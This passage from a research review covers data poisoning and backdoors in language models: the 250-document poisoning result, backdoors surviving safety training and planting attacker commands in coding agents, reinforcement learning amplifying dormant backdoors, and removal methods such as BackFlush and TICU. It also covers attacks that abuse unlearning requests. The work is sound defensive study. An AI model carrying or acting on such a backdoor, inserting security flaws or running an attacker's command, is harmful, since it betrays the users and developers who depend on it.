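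Later versions of the attack require less of the attacker at the time of deletion. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), the attacker strengthens a backdoor by requesting the removal of unaltered examples. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the attacker plants a dormant backdoor using only correctly labelled pictures.

### Deletion that forces retraining

The slow-down attack raises the developer's computing costs without changing the model's answers. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) applied it to an unlearning method for simple linear classifiers that guarantees a close match with retraining. The method makes a quick influence-function update for each deletion and tracks an upper bound on the accumulated error. When that bound passes a set threshold, the method retrains from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as an update.

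Suppose the threshold is 100 and an ordinary deletion adds 0.75. The developer can process 133 requests before retraining. An attacker who contributes examples that each add 12 when deleted can force retraining after every eight or nine deletions.

In tests on handwritten 3s and 8s, the attack cut the number of deletions between retrainings from 132 to about 8. Across four datasets the fall was between 67 and 94 per cent, and under some settings every malicious request triggered retraining. The attack worked equally well when the attacker had only similar data, not the real training set. The classifier's accuracy barely changed, so routine tests would not reveal the problem.

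The slow-down does not affect methods whose running time is independent of the data, such as the exact formulas for linear regression. For other methods, the developer can make the model less sensitive to single examples by adding noise and penalising large weights more heavily. The strongest such setting allowed 512 malicious deletions between retrainings, but accuracy before any deletions fell from about 95 to 92 per cent. The developer could also reject unusually influential examples before training, but this would exclude some contributed in good faith.

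Marchant and colleagues studied only linear models. The harm would be greater for a large network, because each retraining costs much more, but they noted that nobody yet had a comparable guarantee for deep networks. A company could also collect requests and retrain once a month, which limits what it spends on retraining. How long it may wait is a legal question, because the European rules call for erasure "without undue delay".

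### Screening requests and checking results

One simple safeguard is to keep a digital fingerprint of every training example and refuse any deletion request that does not match one. This stops people from requesting the deletion of altered data that was never in the training set. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, write that it would also defeat the slow-down attack. But in Marchant and colleagues' version of that attack, and in camouflaged poisoning, the altered examples are already in the training set, so their fingerprints would match.

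Ma and colleagues designed an attack that passes such a check. The attacker contributes examples that condense the information in many ordinary ones, which improves the model, and later asks for them to be deleted. These examples made up no more than 1 per cent of the training data, but removing them with approximate methods cut accuracy by up to 50 per cent. Retraining should be much safer, since the model can relearn the same information from the ordinary examples that remain.

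Language models may be open to abuse even by attackers who have prepared nothing in advance. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the normal request procedure, without planted data or access to the model's internals. It also cites work showing that anyone who can compare a model before and after a deletion may be able to reconstruct the deleted data, which would harm the person who requested the deletion.

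Screening deletion requests therefore offers limited protection, especially where the law entitles people to make them. Developers can also test the new model before releasing it. Testing would easily catch a collapse in accuracy, but could miss a camouflaged attack, which may change the answer to a single picture. Once someone notices the wrong answer, Delta-Influence could use it to trace the poison. The method handled Witches' Brew, which prepares its poison in the same way as camouflaged poisoning, but neither study tested Delta-Influence on camouflaged poisoning itself.

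## Removing backdoors from language models

A backdoor in a language model stays hidden until somebody uses the trigger, so the developer may have no wrong answer to trace. The training data is also far too large to read. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, however much clean text the training data contains.

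### The 250-document result

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger word and to behave normally otherwise.

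They measured perplexity, or how unpredictable the output became, when they added the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, and a rise of 50 means visibly damaged text. With 100 documents the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Doubling or halving the clean text for the two smaller models made little difference. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

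A developer who read a random 1 per cent of such a dataset would find two or three of the 250 documents. Most of the image experiments assumed that the developer had found at least a tenth of the poison, which looks optimistic here.

Producing gibberish is harmless and easy to learn. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code or bypassing safeguards, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

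### What ordinary training leaves behind

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours those that score well. Developers would not need a special method for removing backdoors if fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reliably removed them.

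In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training can fail to remove backdoors from language models. A backdoor that made a model insert security flaws into code was still active after reinforcement learning meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. Souly and colleagues note that backdoors in that study were more likely to persist in larger models, but that Hubinger's team had not planted them during pretraining.

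Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured the effect of each post-training stage on programming agents (models that edit and run code by themselves). They started with models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters in which the trigger worked every time. Fine-tuning on clean examples cut the trigger's success rate to 8, 20 and 7 per cent respectively. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7, 20 and 8 per cent. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so reinforcement learning made no measurable difference in this comparison.

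Training on clean data can greatly weaken a backdoor without removing it. A success rate of 7 per cent may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

In June 2026, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues reported in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that unlearning one backdoor can also suppress others. They propose that developers plant backdoors of their own and then unlearn them, in the hope that any unknown ones will disappear too.

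The researchers used a small and a large model from each of three families (Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon), with one to eight billion parameters. Each model had eight backdoors. Two switched the text to French or German, two made it very positive or very negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". The triggers they planted were strings of three unusual words.

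They planted the backdoors by continuing to pretrain the model on web text for 50 steps of 1,024 passages each. For each backdoor, 1 per cent of the passages (about 500) contained the trigger followed by the planted behaviour. To unlearn one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 more steps on other passages, 1 per cent of which contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the passage's ordinary continuation. The model thus learned to ignore that trigger, while the other seven never appeared in the unlearning data. Gradient ascent only pushes the model away from the attacker's output, whereas this procedure also trains it towards normal text.

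The researchers then added each trigger to 1,000 new passages and counted how often it worked. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the French trigger worked nearly every time before unlearning. Unlearning the German backdoor, or either of the two that changed the case of letters, suppressed the French one, but unlearning "Bob" left it almost unchanged. Training for 20 steps on clean text alone did not weaken the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect.

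The two fixed sentences were the exception in every model. In the large Llama, they still appeared nearly every time after the researchers unlearned other kinds of backdoor. Unlearning "Bob" or "Alice", however, had some effect on the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change of style does.

Removing the backdoors left scores on three standard tests within about a point of those of models that had trained on clean text instead. Some models lost more when the backdoors were planted. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the larger Qwen3 fell from 74.7 to 70.0 and the smaller one from 60.3 to 54.0, while the large Llama lost about one point. The researchers attribute these losses to the continued training on web text rather than to the backdoors. A developer who adopted their proposal would still have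 to accept the losses or find a better mixture of text.

### Predicting when removal carries over

Bouger and colleagues looked inside the models to find out why some removals carry over. A language model consists of many components, including attention heads, which move information between words. For each component, they compared the activations, the numbers it produces, before and after a removal. Averaged over passages ending in a given trigger, this gives one "shift" per component. They then compared two removals:

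distance = sum over all components of | shift from removal A − shift from removal B |

Suppose a model has three components, and unlearning the French backdoor directly shifts them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on passages with the French trigger. Unlearning the German backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same passages, so its distance from the direct French removal is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. Unlearning "Bob" shifts them by 0.1, 0.4 and 0, for a distance of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1. On these passages, the German removal is therefore much closer to the direct French removal than the "Bob" removal is.

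In the real models, a trigger usually kept working until this distance fell below a certain level, and then its success rate dropped sharply. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining success rate was 0.87 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in Gaperon.

These correlations are high, but a defender cannot use them to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating the distance requires the trigger and a model from which someone has already removed that backdoor. Two models that have both stopped responding to the French trigger will also tend to have similar activations when processing it, so a small distance may be a result of successful removal rather than its cause. The distance might still help a developer choose a varied set of backdoors to plant.

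*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that deliberately tries to bring the backdoors together. The method plants two known backdoors and adds a loss term that pulls the model's internal states for the two triggers towards each other. It then trains the model to answer correctly when those triggers appear. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attacker's trigger came to produce internal states close to those of the planted triggers. Lin and colleagues think the planted response overwrites the attacker's, so correcting the planted response also corrects the attacker's.

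They also disabled single attention heads in the layers that mattered most. This reduced the success of the attacker's trigger by 40 per cent on average before the planting and by 94 per cent afterwards. The planting seems to have made the old backdoor depend on fewer parts of the network, much as REM steers bad data into neurons that can be deleted.

Across the tests, the attacker's trigger still worked 4.41 per cent of the time on average. Fine-tuning instead on clean examples of a sentiment task left the trigger working 41 per cent of the time in one model and about 90 per cent in two others.

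### BackFlush

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) remove backdoors without planting any. They teach the suspect model harmless new material and then make it unlearn that material, which they report also removes existing backdoors. In their tests, the new material was a set of science questions, and the model also trained on trivia questions throughout to preserve its abilities.

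The unlearning step acts on the model's internal representation of the science questions, a list of numbers from the last layer. It rotates this list towards its opposite by minimising

rotation loss = 1 − cos(current representation, −original representation)

If the original representation is (3, 4), the target is (−3, −4). The loss starts at 2 and falls to 1 when the representation is at right angles to the original, for example at (4, −3). It reaches 0 at the target, which gives training a stopping point that gradient ascent lacks.

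The table gives the results for three models. The perplexity figures come from simple children's stories, and lower is better.

| Method | Trigger works, % (Mistral / Llama / Qwen) | Perplexity (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.6 / 93.3 / 98.5 | 5.7 / 5.8 / 5.5 |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 13.3 / 27.1 / 22.9 | 10.6 / 9.1 / 8.7 |
| BackFlush with gradient ascent | 1.4 / 2.1 / 2.3 | 10.5 / 11.4 / 9.2 |
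| BackFlush with rotation | 1.0 / 0.8 / 0.7 | 6.4 / 7.3 / 6.1 |

With rotation, perplexity rose by 11 to 25 per cent, and accuracy on clean questions changed by less than two percentage points. All seven rival methods did much worse. The method of Lin and colleagues did far worse in this comparison than in their own tests, perhaps because the triggers differed, or because researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

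Rachapudi and colleagues call BackFlush "knowledge-free" because the defender does not need to know the trigger or the attacker's chosen response. The defender does need clean data, and detecting a backdoor also requires a clean model for comparison. To check for one, the defender starts training both models on a new, artificial backdoor. The suspect model's loss starts lower than the clean model's if it has a backdoor, apparently because it has already learned to link odd triggers to odd responses. In tests on a small Llama model, the gap was about the same whether the model had one backdoor or nine.

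The comparison does not include a model trained only on the trivia questions for the same length of time, so it is unclear how much the science questions and the rotation contribute. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the Llama and Qwen models, with one billion parameters each in the text but eight and seven billion in the results table.

A developer can prove ownership of a model by planting a watermark, in this case a secret trigger with a fixed response. BackFlush with rotation left the watermark working, while the version with gradient ascent destroyed it. Keeping the watermark is useful to the owner, but Rachapudi and colleagues say that watermarks and backdoors work by the same mechanism. BackFlush with rotation might therefore also spare an attacker's trigger.

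### Trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning

Unlearning can stop a trigger from producing the attacker's chosen label without removing the backdoor. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) warn in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* that after gradient ascent, a trigger may still control a text classifier and cause it to produce another wrong label.

Their method, TICU, pairs each clean text with a copy that contains the trigger and trains the model to treat both alike. It minimises

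ordinary loss on clean text + difference in predictions + 0.1 × difference in internal representations + 0.05 × squared change in the weights

The idea resembles the counterfactual pairs in Fast Model Debias, but uses a trigger instead of a false cue. The last term keeps the model close to its starting point, and leaving it out did the most damage in the tests.

TICU requires much more knowledge than BackFlush, because the defender has to insert the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues used a detector to look for small, tight clusters among the training texts, then estimated the trigger from the words, phrases or sentence structures that the clustered texts shared. The defender therefore needs the poisoned training data and a working detector. The researchers did not measure the detector's accuracy or test TICU with perfect knowledge of the trigger.

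The experiments covered five models of 66 million to about 7 billion parameters, three classification tasks and three kinds of trigger, for a total of 45 combinations. Each test compared the model's accuracy on texts containing the trigger after unlearning with that of a model retrained on clean data. TICU came closer to the retrained model than the best competing method did in 30 of the 45 combinations. For example, when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure in film reviews, Llama 2's accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 0.4 percentage points after TICU and by 12.1 after negative preference optimisation.

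In one of the Mistral tests, every method failed against the same kind of trigger, a sentence structure. On news articles rewritten with that structure, accuracy was 46.8 per cent after TICU and 45.9 per cent after the best of the other methods, compared with 78.5 per cent for the retrained model. A sentence structure is harder to isolate than a word, so the estimated trigger may have been poor.

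Utility fell only slightly. Accuracy on clean texts was generally within three percentage points of the best rival's, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. But all the tests involved choosing among two to four labels, so they provide no direct evidence about chatbots, which can respond to a trigger in countless ways and usually have no single right answer to restore.

### Whether the backdoor is gone or only silent

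If a backdoor rarely works after a repair, the repair may have removed it or only suppressed it. The difference matters because later training can strengthen a backdoor that is rarely active. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (November 2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 that were active in no more than 0.2 per cent of tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data, the backdoors were active in 40 to 98 per cent of tests on the kinds of prompt used in that training, and 13 to 30 per cent on new kinds. The planted behaviour helped the models score well, so the training reinforced it.

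In one run, the measured rate stayed at zero for the first 144 training steps and then climbed to nearly 100 per cent, so a developer who tested the model at step 100 would have found nothing wrong.

The experiment does not prove that an unlearned backdoor can return in the same way, because these backdoors were weak from the start and nobody had tried to unlearn them. A backdoor that produces gibberish or insults would also earn no reward. When the researchers used a weaker dose of poison in Qwen, the same reinforcement learning failed to amplify the backdoor. Still, BackFlush leaves rates of about 1 per cent, which are higher than the rates from which Lai and colleagues' backdoors recovered.

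Brief retraining on a few examples would be a more direct test, as it was for the Harry Potter model. If a repaired model relearned the old trigger much faster than a clean model could learn it, some of the backdoor would still be in the weights. Neither Bouger and colleagues nor Rachapudi and colleagues report such a test. BackFlush's detection procedure could serve a similar purpose, since a repaired model that still learned new backdoors unusually easily would be suspicious.

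### Whether planted backdoors resemble an attacker's

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their triggers were similar, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of three odd words. To check this, they replaced the trigger for the backdoor that makes text positive with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but unlearning the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The test provides little evidence either way, because these two backdoors had only weakly influenced each other before the change.

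The behaviour a backdoor produces matters as much as its trigger. Someone attacking a programming agent might want it to run one particular command. The nearest equivalent among the eight planted behaviours is producing a fixed sentence, and removing other backdoors failed to suppress the ones that did this. The method worked best between backdoors that change the language of the output and those that change its case, which an attacker has little reason to plant.

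Bouger and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew which backdoors defenders usually plant could design one that responds differently. A developer could keep its planted backdoors secret and vary them, but nobody has yet tested the method against an attacker trying to evade it.

### Whether fine-tuned backdoors can stand in for pretrained ones

Most experiments on removal plant the backdoor in a finished model, which takes far less computation than pretraining a new one. Gaperon allowed a more realistic test because its developers had included French and German backdoors in its original pretraining data. Bouger and colleagues added six more backdoors afterwards. In the eight-billion-parameter version, unlearning either language backdoor also removed the other. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor, one of the six added later, reduced the success of both language backdoors.

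That last result is the best evidence for their proposal, since the defenders weakened two existing backdoors by planting and removing one of their own. But this did not eliminate the two backdoors, and both were of a kind that the lower-case removal had also affected in Llama.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, and it was stronger in the larger models. In the largest model, one kind of trigger produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, and another kind did so on 10.5 per cent.

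The 92.7 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 7 to 20 per cent that Zhan and colleagues found for backdoors planted by fine-tuning, because they counted single attempts. An attack with an independent 8 per cent chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 93 per cent of the time. The two studies therefore do not establish that backdoors from pretraining are harder to remove.

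The results suggest that backdoors differ in when they take effect. Those inserted during fine-tuning were strongest at the start and faded with clean training. Those in Hu and colleagues' models had little effect straight after pretraining and emerged once clean fine-tuning had taught the models the format of a conversation. A developer who tested for backdoors before clean fine-tuning could conclude that there was nothing to remove.
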